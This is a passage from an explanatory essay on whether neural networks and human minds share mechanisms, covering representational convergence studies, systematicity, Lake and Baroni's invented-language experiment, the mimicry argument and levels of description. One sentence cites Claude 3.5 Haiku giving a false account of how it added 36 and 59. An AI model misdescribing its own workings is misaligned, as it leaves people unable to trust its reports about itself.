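3. For each item, list its *k* nearest neighbours in each model.
4. Count how many neighbours are on both lists, divide by *k*, and average over all the items.

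Here is a made-up example with five items and *k* = 2:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, goldfish | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, goldfish | 0.5 |
| Goldfish | carrot, cat | cat, dog | 0.5 |
| Carrot | goldfish, cat | goldfish, dog | 0.5 |

The vision model puts the goldfish near the carrot, perhaps because both are orange, while the language model puts it with the other pets. The average overlap is 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random lists, because each list contains two of the four other items. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and lists of ten neighbours, for which the chance score is about 0.01.

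Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations agreed with those of the vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

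### Broad agreement and fine disagreement

Part of the trend came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score higher for two reasons unrelated to real similarity. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of the vectors, and vectors with more dimensions get higher scores on these measures by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

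To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their pictures, repeated the calculation many times, and counted only agreement above the level shuffling produced. On one standard measure of overall arrangement, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

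Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this agreement between vision and language models is coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models may both match one car with another just because there are few cars to choose from. With millions of pictures and captions to choose from, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

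Enlarging the set to 15 million items while still counting ten neighbours lowered agreement between a vision model and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language held steady only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set. The earlier studies counted ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so they had been measuring agreement about broad categories.

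More detailed captions raised the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge without agreeing more with vision models, so the 2024 trend did not continue on those tests. It did partly continue on two measures closer to predicting text.

These results count against a single shared model of reality, but they are compatible with the contravariance principle, which predicts agreement only where tasks have the same requirements. Predicting text and processing pictures are different tasks, and a distinction that matters for one, such as a car's pose, may not matter for the other.

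Philosophical critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align, but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the networks are converging on. The probabilities of events are facts about the world, not a representation that networks could come to share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state occurs both when a horse is present and when a cow is present on a dark night, correlation cannot show whether it represents horses or "horses or cows in the dark". The paper suggests studying representations by the tasks they serve, which would mean finding out what a network does with the state.

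### Structures that linguists had already described

Nearest neighbours are a crude basis for comparison. Linguists have much more detailed proposals about how people represent sentences, most of which predate modern language models.

In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that statistics could not explain why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, since presumably neither had ever occurred in English. Many linguists concluded that grammar requires formal rules operating on structured symbols. Designers do not build such rules into language models. If the models develop grammatical structure anyway, that is evidence of convergence.

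Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that the same tasks lead to the same solutions. To test whether a model has learned grammar, they compare sentences that differ in a single word, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", which uses rarer words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 favoured the right verb in all but a few cases of this kind, while people produce the right one about 85% of the time.

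Language models also do well with clauses nested inside other clauses, and with questions in which a word such as "what" belongs with a gap later in the sentence. But a model could pass some tests of these abilities with shortcuts. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a program that only counts short sequences of words does fairly well on parts of one standard grammar test. In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they put more weight on experiments that examine a model's internal activity and change it to see how the output responds. They say these experiments show that models represent nested structure in a form that generalises across languages. They also say that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do.

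The reply mentions two experiments that are directly relevant to contravariance. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first "is" works for simpler sentences, but here it produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" McCoy and colleagues trained networks of an older design to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a different, more realistic objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. The data fit both rules, and the training objective determined which one the networks learned.

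Futrell and Mahowald also cite work by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues as evidence that networks and brains converge. According to The Transmitter, Hosseini and the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko looked for sentences that different language models represent differently, and found that none of the models matched people's brain responses to them. Hosseini then chose sentences on which the models agreed, and those representations did match the human data. One would expect this if models and brains share a solution and each model adds its own peculiarities. It also means that how much they converge depends on the sentences chosen. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) similarly suggests that individual inputs can push both models and people towards agreement or disagreement.

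### Other explanations for the agreement

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which already has grammatical structure, so a model may have that structure only because its data did. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that vision and language models would be expected to agree broadly because their internet data overlaps. If so, the similarity is real but comes from human data, as the first view holds, and there is less reason to expect it in a system that learned from something else. The separate units for faces are harder to explain this way, because a photograph of a face contains no information about which units should process it.

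Researchers' choices may also make systems more alike, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want AI to reason like people and favour designs that suit the available chips.

The amount of data matters too. *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, is sympathetic to the contravariance principle but questions whether it holds here, because language models learn from about 30 trillion words and people from roughly 100 million, a 300,000-fold difference. A child has to generalise from relatively few examples, whereas a model with far more can learn many patterns case by case, so the two may reach similar abilities without having solved the same problem.

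Two systems with similar internal states may use them differently. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her colleagues found units in an image-recognition network that were active only when certain objects were present. When the team traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify objects. A comparison based only on activity could still match such units with brain cells that do contribute to recognition. Dobs's ablation experiment is better evidence of a shared organisation because it tested what the units contributed.

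### Whether language is a single problem

The linguist Philip Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, questions whether the contravariance principle applies to language. He argues that recognising objects is one problem with competing constraints, whereas language is hard partly because it breaks into very distinct subproblems.

The principle that the same tasks lead to the same solutions depends on how tightly a task constrains the whole solution. Suppose language consisted of five independent subproblems, each with three workable solutions. The whole task would be hard because it had many parts, but it would still have 3⁵ = 243 solutions, and two systems that chose among them at random would have a 1 in 243 chance of choosing the same one.

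Resnik adds that exceptions to convergence are easy to find, in biology as well as in computing. For example, two programs can work out the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two, in different ways. An iterative program starts at the beginning, keeps track of the last two numbers, and reaches the tenth number, 55, after eight additions. A recursive program works out the tenth number by working out the ninth and the eighth, each in the same way, and needs 54 additions because it repeats earlier work.

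Like the two sorting programs, the two Fibonacci programs reach the same result by different steps, but their task is easy. If they had to produce the hundredth number, the recursive one would need about 350 billion billion additions, which would take more than 11,000 years at a billion a second. A time limit would rule it out, as the contravariance principle predicts, but more than one solution would remain because there are other fast ways to calculate Fibonacci numbers.

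Futrell and Mahowald reply that language is more like vision than Resnik allows. They think psycholinguists have put too much emphasis on dividing language into sound, grammar, meaning and use in context, and cite experiments from the 1990s that suggest people process these together. For example, readers of "the defendant examined by the lawyer" may at first think the defendant did the examining. They have much less trouble with "the evidence examined by the lawyer", because evidence cannot examine anything. They are using meaning while still working out the grammar.

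If the parts of language interact like this, a solution to one part has to fit the solutions to the others, which would rule out many of the 243 combinations. That weakens Resnik's objection. But the experiments show only how people process sentences, and another system might master language by processing them differently. Futrell and Mahowald accept that convergence may be possible in theory without happening in practice, and that only further study of the models can show how much convergence there is.

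## The view that machine mechanisms differ in kind

People who hold this view usually accept that language models use language well, but they deny that good performance reveals how the models do it. They expect the models to use different steps from humans, built from different basic operations, rather than the same steps done faster or less reliably. Some arguments for the view aim to show that the mechanisms differ, while others show only that human-like output cannot rule out a difference.

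### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Resnik doubts that language is a single problem, and also asks readers to imagine two aliens whose species evolved separately from life on Earth for billions of years. Within a year on Earth, they absorb almost everything people have ever written and become superb conversationalists. They let scientists probe their "brain-boxes" freely, but Resnik sees no reason to expect the scientists to find mechanisms that correspond to human ones. Yet many people assume that a language model must work in a human way because it is so good at something so human. Resnik calls this the "argument from amazingness", and other critics call it the ascription fallacy.

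Sharks and dolphins, for example, both have to find prey in water, but sharks can sense the weak electric fields that other animals give off, while dolphins make clicks and listen for the echoes. Someone who knew only how many fish each animal caught could not tell which sense it used.

Resnik contrasts language models with the animals that medical researchers study in place of people. Researchers use mice to study how tumours form because mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with humans, and ferrets to study influenza because their lungs are similar to human lungs. In both cases, they had evidence of a shared mechanism before they relied on the animal. Resnik thinks such evidence is missing for language models, but still considers them useful tools. For example, researchers can use a model's probabilities to estimate how predictable a word is to readers, without assuming that the model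 reads as people do.

Futrell and Mahowald think the aliens are a good comparison with the current situation, but they believe we could still learn something from the alien brains. If dolphin scientists found sharks, they would learn that hunting in water does not require echoes, and could look for a more abstract description that fits both animals. This is a good defence of studying language models, but it does not show that the models work as people do. The dolphin scientists would learn from the sharks even if the two mechanisms had nothing in common, and Futrell and Mahowald accept that "there will surely be divergences".

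Resnik's examples have limits too. The aliens arrived with brains that evolution had already shaped, and would presumably use them to learn English. A language model starts training with random weights, so human text has far more influence on its mechanism. Sharks and dolphins are also a standard example of convergent evolution. Dolphins descend from land mammals but evolved a streamlined body and fins much like a shark's, apparently because swimming fast limits an animal's shape more than finding prey limits its senses. So success at a task does not guarantee a shared mechanism, but the comparison gives no reason to think mechanisms usually differ.

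*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) holds that human language depends on a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical thoughts recursively, putting one structure inside another of the same kind, as in "Mary thinks that John knows that it is raining". On this view, a language model only captures statistical patterns in strings of words.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion does not follow even if this description of human language is entirely correct. Children learn language from a stream of sound, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Likewise, training on strings of words does not prevent a model from developing hierarchical structure. Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether networks do develop the kind of structure that thought requires.

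### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are the wrong kind of system to explain thought. They started from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this tie between related abilities *systematicity*. A native speaker who knows how to say one of these sentences also knows how to say the other, while a tourist with a phrase book might know only one.

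If thoughts have parts, it is easy to explain why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Both thoughts would contain John, Mary and loving, and their arrangement would determine who loves whom. Anyone who has these parts and can arrange them one way can also arrange them the other way. But a neural network might represent the two thoughts as unrelated patterns of activation, and learning one would not give it the other. If the mind were such a network, some people should be able to think only one of the two thoughts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that there are no such people.

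*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows how to test for a difference in mechanism. A language has ten names and ten predicates, such as "runs" or "is tall", which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows what the 20 words mean and how to combine them. Another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two are weakly equivalent, since they understand the same sentences. But suppose both learn one sentence with a new name, such as "Zoe runs". The first speaker can immediately understand the other nine sentences about Zoe, while the second understands only the sentence they learned.

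Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, meaning one that builds thoughts from parts and manipulates them by rules. The brain might be such a network. Russin and colleagues present this as a dilemma for anyone who uses networks to explain thought. A network that is not systematic is a poor model of the mind, but one that is systematic merely implements a symbolic system, and that system provides the explanation.

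Only the first half of this dilemma supports a difference in kind between machines and people. If a trained network had learned to build thoughts from parts, it would share with people the feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered essential.

Critics also found problems with the argument itself. David Chalmers pointed out that if some networks can implement symbolic systems, no property shared by all networks can prevent a network from being systematic. Robert Hadley objected that a programmer could also write a symbolic system that is not systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, answer that this would take an extra restriction, such as a rule that Ann can introduce people but nobody can introduce Ann. Unlike networks, symbolic systems are systematic by default.

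### How a network can represent parts

Paul Smolensky, a computer scientist, worked out how a network could combine parts without a separate symbol for each. He calls the method the *tensor product representation* in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. It gives a vector to each thing and another to each role a thing can play. To represent "John loves Mary", the network multiplies every number in John's vector by every number in the vector for the lover's role. It does the same for Mary and the role of the one loved, then adds the two results.

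As a made-up example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Four units can then represent either thought:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved one | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** (sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved one | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
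| **Mary loves John** (sum) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

No unit stands for John or Mary, and every activation in a complete thought mixes the two. The network can still identify the lover by multiplying each pair of activations by the lover's role, (1, 1), and adding the products. For "John loves Mary", the first pair gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. Halving these gives (1, 2), which is John. For "Mary loves John", the same calculation gives 6 and 2, and halving these gives (3, 1), which is Mary. A network that uses this method for one of the thoughts can also use it for the other.

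According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky agreed that a symbolic system is systematic almost automatically, while making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity. The method counters the claim that networks cannot represent structured thoughts. But a designer has to build the network to be systematic, so the method does not show that an ordinary network would become systematic through training.

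### An experiment with invented words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether training could do this by giving people and a network the same problems. They invented a small language in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for ways of arranging them:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
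| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |

"Fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. Someone who has worked out these rules can answer "wif blicket dax kiki lug" without having seen that phrase before. The words before "kiki" give green, red, green, and "kiki" puts the blue from "lug" in front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

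Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples and asked them to respond to 10 new instructions. The participants' answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, whereas random guessing would get a two-circle answer right only 2.8% of the time. Their mistakes also followed patterns. In about a quarter of these mistakes, they gave one circle for every word, as if words like "fep" were colours too.

The network was a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 sets of problems, each with its own randomly generated rules, so remembering what "dax" meant in one set would not help in the next. During the test the weights stayed fixed, and the network had to work out what the words meant from the examples in its input. In the best training run, its answers were right 82.4% of the time when Lake and Baroni sampled them from the network's probabilities, and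 100% of the time when they took its top-rated answer.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The similarity between 82.4% and 80.7% is weak evidence for this, because they had mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The results on standard benchmarks are more impressive. In one test, a transformer with ordinary training got 99% of answers wrong when it had to use the verb "jump" in new combinations after seeing it only by itself. With the new training, it got 0.2% wrong. However, even with the new training, it failed every time on tests that required longer answers than in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure.

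Two later papers examined the trained network more closely. Lake and Baroni had kept 200 problem sets separate from training to check the network's progress. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of these used a combination of rules that had also occurred in training, with only the words and colours changed, so the network might have done well partly by remembering these combinations. When they ran every test question ten times, the network was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time on the three worst problem sets. In the worst one, it kept confusing a word that meant "twice" with one that meant "three times". These are the worst results from a large collection, so they show that the network can fail on simple rules, not that it usually does.

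Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's examples and changed only the question. They tried 100 new questions, each with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network was right for every pairing on 51 of the questions and wrong for every pairing on 25. One question required a colour that the network had seen only on its own. The network was right 62% of the time when this colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the colour makes no difference to the rules.

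The network could also learn rules that repeat a colour two to eight times, the range covered in its training, but not a rule that repeats it nine times or one that leaves it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training included rules that produced fewer circles and rules that produced more.

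The researchers did not give people the same questions, but it is hard to believe that someone who could repeat a colour three times and five times could not repeat it four times. The pattern of errors is therefore better evidence of a non-human mechanism than a low score would be. People also fail at hard problems, but this network's failures depended more on what its training data contained than on how hard the problem was.

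However, the network was very small and trained only on this game, and large language models may work differently. GPT-4 scored 58% on the task in 2023, but models have improved greatly since. Other critics had tested language models by asking them to suppose that "glart" can mean an alien creature or the act of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic. It gave the answer the critics wanted, and added that the answer might change if the verb's subject and object were swapped. Futrell and Mahowald do not recommend judging models by single questions, but this one requires the kind of recombination that systematicity involves.

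Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfect behaviour would not meet the original challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why nobody can think only one of the two thoughts about John and Mary. A list of memorised sentences may happen to include both without explaining why they go together. This is a fair reading of the 1988 argument, so more behavioural tests cannot settle the matter. Researchers would have to look inside a network to see whether it uses the same representation of John in both sentences.

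If it does, the explanation is the one Fodor and Pylyshyn gave for people, and the argument no longer supports a difference in kind. Russin and colleagues think modern networks have plausibly escaped the first half of the dilemma. Woydt and colleagues say networks have not yet learned to be systematic, but they acknowledge that other researchers have found *circuits* in language models that behave like symbolic procedures. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

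### The mimicry argument

Human-like behaviour is normally good evidence of what is going on inside, because in people the two go together. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that it is much weaker evidence when people built a system to reproduce that behaviour. Their argument is about consciousness (whether the system has experiences, such as pleasure or suffering) and does not directly address how the system thinks.

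The idea of mimicry in this argument comes from biology. In the standard example, a monarch butterfly's wing pattern indicates that it is toxic, and birds learn to avoid it. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because birds that avoid monarchs also avoid butterflies that resemble them.

Mimicry in this sense needs more than resemblance. A cloud may look like a dog, but its shape isn't explained by how people react to it. A toy that says "hello" is a mimic because its makers gave it that sound for children to recognise as a greeting, and the toy has no intention of greeting anyone.

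The argument then runs as follows:

1. If something mimics a feature that indicates a certain trait in the original, the resemblance is not normally enough to show that the mimic has the trait.
2. Many AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in people.
3. Therefore, those features are not enough to show that these systems are conscious.

In support of the second premise, Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that a language model's initial training rewards it only for matching human text. The model's text would change if people had written different things about the same world, but not if the world had been different and people had written the same things. Children also copy what adults say, but a child who repeats a new word for an object usually does so because they have understood what the word refers to.

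Schwitzgebel and Pober leave open the possibility that AI systems are conscious, because a mimic may have the trait it mimics. If the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern were to produce a toxin, viceroys would be toxic too. Very demanding mimicry might even require the trait, since the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. The argument removes only one reason for believing that a system is conscious, and there could be others.

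Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that later training can make a model less of a mimic by rewarding correct answers or successful actions. A model that learns to write programs by running them gets a reward when a program works, whether or not the program resembles anything a person wrote. They still think the main abilities of current language models depend on patterns from the initial training. They say the argument would not apply to a system that learned mainly by interacting directly with the world.

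They view aliens very differently. If visitors from space communicated and cooperated in complex ways, they would assume the visitors were conscious unless there was some reason for doubt. Otherwise, humans would be strangely lucky to be among the few intelligent species with experiences. By this reasoning, Resnik's two aliens are probably conscious, even if their brains work nothing like human ones. So whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it thinks by human steps.

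The same reasoning can apply to traits other than consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober apply it to knowledge. They say that when a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, this is good evidence that the person knows it, but the same sentence from a chatbot is weaker evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false description of how it added 36 and 59 is a clear example, because the same description from a person would probably be true.

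The argument from mimicry is weaker when applied to abilities. A system that keeps getting new sums right must have some way of working them out, so its correct answers are more than an outward sign of being able to add. Mimicry is therefore a reason to distrust a model's human-like descriptions of itself, but not to think that its abilities are fake or that its mechanisms differ from human ones.

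### Which physical differences would change the steps

The artificial unit began as a simplified description of a brain cell. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Russin and colleagues explain that modern units still resemble neurons in one way: both combine their inputs and fire once the total is high enough. In other respects, designers have moved away from biology. Resnik cites the psychologist Jay McClelland, who recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, persuaded colleagues that looking to biology for inspiration was the wrong approach.

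Brains and computers differ physically, but many physical differences do not affect the steps of thought. A clerk who switches from a pencil to a pen still calculates the same way. A physical difference matters here if it changes the basic operations a system can use or the order in which it uses them. This test assumes multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental or computational state can occur in different physical systems.

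Neurons communicate mostly in *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that are all about the same size, while an artificial unit passes on a number. If all that matters is how often a neuron fires, the number can stand for the firing rate, and the two differ only in hardware. Sometimes the exact timing matters too. People locate a sound partly by differences of less than a thousandth of a second between its arrival at each ear. But a network could receive that time difference as a number and use it in the same way, so the steps might still match.

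The brain also has many kinds of cells, whereas the units within a layer of an artificial network are usually all alike. Most neurons either excite the cells they connect to or inhibit them, while one artificial unit can do both, because some of its connections can have positive weights and others negative. Two neurons of opposite types could do the work of one such unit. Conversely, a neuron can do some processing in its branches before it fires, so several units may be needed to match it. These differences complicate any comparison of parts, but do not by themselves imply that brains and networks carry out different steps.

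Chemical signalling is harder to dismiss as a difference in kind. A wire could carry a signal from one neuron to the next, but chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline also spread more widely and change how whole groups of neurons respond, sometimes for minutes. The same circuit can then treat the same input differently. This may change the steps of thought themselves, as when a frightened person stops comparing options and takes the first one that comes to mind. A language model has no such chemicals, but earlier text can change how it processes later text. Only a study of the particular model could show whether this ever plays a similar part.

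Using a body to carry out part of a task changes the steps involved. A child who adds on their fingers uses them to store an intermediate result, so moving a finger is a step in the addition. A language model on its own cannot do this, but a robot could, so the difference does not separate people from all machines. Having a body may also affect what a system can learn. Woydt and colleagues cite research on both sides of the question of whether a system must act in the world to understand it or can understand it just by observing.

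The clearest difference in how brains and transformers carry out steps is that brain areas continuously send signals back and forth, so a person can keep thinking about a problem without new input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so if a calculation needs more consecutive steps than its layers can perform, the model has to write out an intermediate result and continue from there. People can also work on paper, but they do not have to write anything down to keep thinking.

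Systems with very different hardware can also share similar processing steps. In a transformer's attention layers, each position in the text produces a query vector and a key vector, and receives information from positions whose keys match its query. In Russin and colleagues' example, the query at a verb might match the key at an earlier or later noun that is the verb's object. Futrell and Mahowald point to recent work by Ryu and Lewis that found transformers surprisingly close to theories of how people use working memory to understand sentences. In theories of this kind, a reader who reaches a verb recalls an earlier noun by matching its features to what the verb requires. The reader and the transformer would then share a step, although the reader takes in words one at a time and the transformer can process a whole passage at once.

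## The view that the answer depends on the level of description

The fourth view holds that whether two systems use the same mechanism depends on the ability being compared and the level of description. A reader and a transformer, for example, might both find a noun by matching its features to a verb, yet differ in almost everything else they do. The answer is still not a matter of taste, because two systems may match at one level and clearly fail to match at another. The main difficulty is deciding how much detail a match should require.

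### Three ways to add 36 and 59

A pupil writes 36 above 59 and starts with the ones. The pupil recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, writes 5 under the ones, and puts a small 1 above the tens. Adding 1, 3 and 5 gives 9, so the answer is 95.

Someone else adds 36 and 59 on a Japanese abacus. Each rod holds one digit and has one bead worth 5 and four worth 1. The user sets the tens rod to 3 and the ones rod to 6, then adds 59 from left to right. Adding 5 to the tens rod makes 8. The ones rod has no room for 9 more, so the user takes 1 off it and adds 1 to the tens rod, since adding 9 is the same as adding 10 and taking away 1. The rods now show 95, and the user never needed to know that 6 and 9 make 15.

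A simple adding circuit works in binary, where the columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each holds a 0 or a 1. The number 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. Each column has a few logic gates that add its two digits to any carry from the column on its right, and send any new carry to the column on its left. Only the column worth 32 has a 1 in both numbers, so the circuit carries once, into the column worth 64. It outputs 1011111, which is 95.

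| Description | Pupil | Abacus user | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the sum of two numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Works in columns and carries from one to the next | yes | yes | yes |
| Works in base ten | yes | yes | no |
| Starts with the smallest column | yes | no | yes |
| Recalls that 6 and 9 make 15 | yes | no | no |
| Uses a brain | yes | yes | no |

The pupil works in base ten, as the abacus user does, but starts with the ones column, as the circuit does. So there is no overall answer to whether the abacus user or the circuit adds more like the pupil.

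Naming one of Marr's levels doesn't settle the matter either. Giving the right sum belongs to the computational level, and using a brain belongs to the implementational level. The other four descriptions all belong to the algorithmic level, yet the three adders match on only one of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make a similar point about gradient descent in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Adam is a version of gradient descent, and a program that runs Adam must also set details such as step size. Two programs can therefore use the same algorithm under one description and different algorithms under a more detailed one.

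Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found that defining "same algorithm" without reference to any level of abstraction leads to absurd results. They tested a graded comparison on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this task, four that sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10 and two that detect duplicates by counting. For each procedure, they built a network by hand and generated 100 variants that kept the procedure but changed the network's design and weights.

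The measure compares how close a network's activations are to those of its own variants and to those of another network. The score is near 1 if there is no difference and near 0 if the network's own variants are almost always closer. The average was 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, although every network was at least 96% accurate. Two sorting networks could therefore count as doing the same thing for someone interested in whether they sort, but not for someone interested in how they sort.

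The answer depends as much on which ability is compared as on the level of description. The pupil can also estimate a sum or notice that 905 must be wrong, which the circuit cannot do. The same pupil may add 25 and 25 from memory rather than in columns. It can also be unclear where one ability ends and another begins. Adding two-digit numbers and adding three-digit numbers look like one ability, so a system that does both has not shown much breadth. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) similarly argues that some of the apparent breadth of Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, consists of variations on a single task.

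### Multiple realisability

This view relies on multiple realisability, which Hilary Putnam defended in the 1960s. An octopus seems to get hungry, though its nervous system is very unlike a person's. It could not get hungry if hunger were just a certain state of the human brain. Putnam concluded that a state counts as hunger because of the role it plays, such as making an animal look for food, and not because of what it is made of.

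In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) use chess to explain what does and does not follow from the thesis of multiple realizability. People can play chess with a wooden set, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. A pawn is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, and no physical property is common to all pawns.

Some philosophers think the thesis is appealing because of uneven descriptions. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that its defenders describe mental states in less detail than brain states. These defenders say a person and an octopus share a single state, hunger, despite large differences in how each behaves when hungry, but they treat small differences in tissue as different brain states. A similar mismatch can arise with the adders. The pupil and the circuit both "carry", but the pupil's carry is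 worth ten and the circuit's is worth a power of two, so they no longer share a state when described in that much detail.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object that many supposed examples differ only in ways that do not matter. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because colour plays no part in removing the cork. By the same reasoning, a wooden abacus and a plastic one are not different realisations of addition. The pupil and the abacus user do differ in a way that matters, because they reach the answer by different steps, but that is also a reason to doubt that they follow the same procedure.

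These objections do not refute the basic thesis, because the three adders all add, but they make it harder to infer a shared mechanism from it. Multiple realisability implies that a network could have the same states as a person at some level, but not that any actual network does.

People have also used the thesis to argue that psychologists can ignore the brain and can learn nothing from networks that merely implement a symbolic system, but McGrath and Russin reject this inference. Someone who knows the rules of chess can learn nothing about them from the shape of the pieces, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching could infer that the pieces in the front row probably all move alike because they look alike. Psychologists are in the second person's position. Physical details can help them find out which steps a system takes, even if another system could take the same steps without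 those details.

### The problem of grain

If two systems can be "the same" at a coarse or a fine level of description, someone has to choose the level. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* attributes to Pylyshyn a 1979 remark that a model with no restrictions on how it works only has to give the right outputs, while a model that meets every possible restriction is a complete human being.

If only the answers have to match, a list of the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 does the same thing as the pupil, but if every detail has to match, even a classmate who writes the carried 1 below the column does not. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the "best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat". Such a model would be useless, because anyone who couldn't understand the cat couldn't understand the model either.

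Pylyshyn's strong equivalence falls between these extremes, since it requires the same steps and basic operations but not the same materials. Richardson and colleagues consider it too demanding and propose a looser standard. Others have proposed ways to score a model against a theory, or to test for a shared step by interfering with that step.

### Comparing how systems work on a problem

Richardson and colleagues compare what a person or machine does over the whole course of solving a problem. They call a match of this kind "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence". *Process equivalence* is a less confusing name for their standard, which has seven features:

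- **Trial and revision:** the solver makes attempts and revises them when they fail.
- **Extension over time:** the solver returns to the problem on separate occasions, and earlier work changes how later work goes.
- **Engagement with uncertainty:** the solver notices when a problem is badly specified and holds off from a confident answer.
- **Feedback from the medium:** the material, such as a proof, a canvas or a set of data, resists the solver and changes the plan.
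- **Framing:** the solver judges which problems and which moves are worthwhile.
- **Accountability:** the solver answers to others, and changes its framing if their objections are sound.
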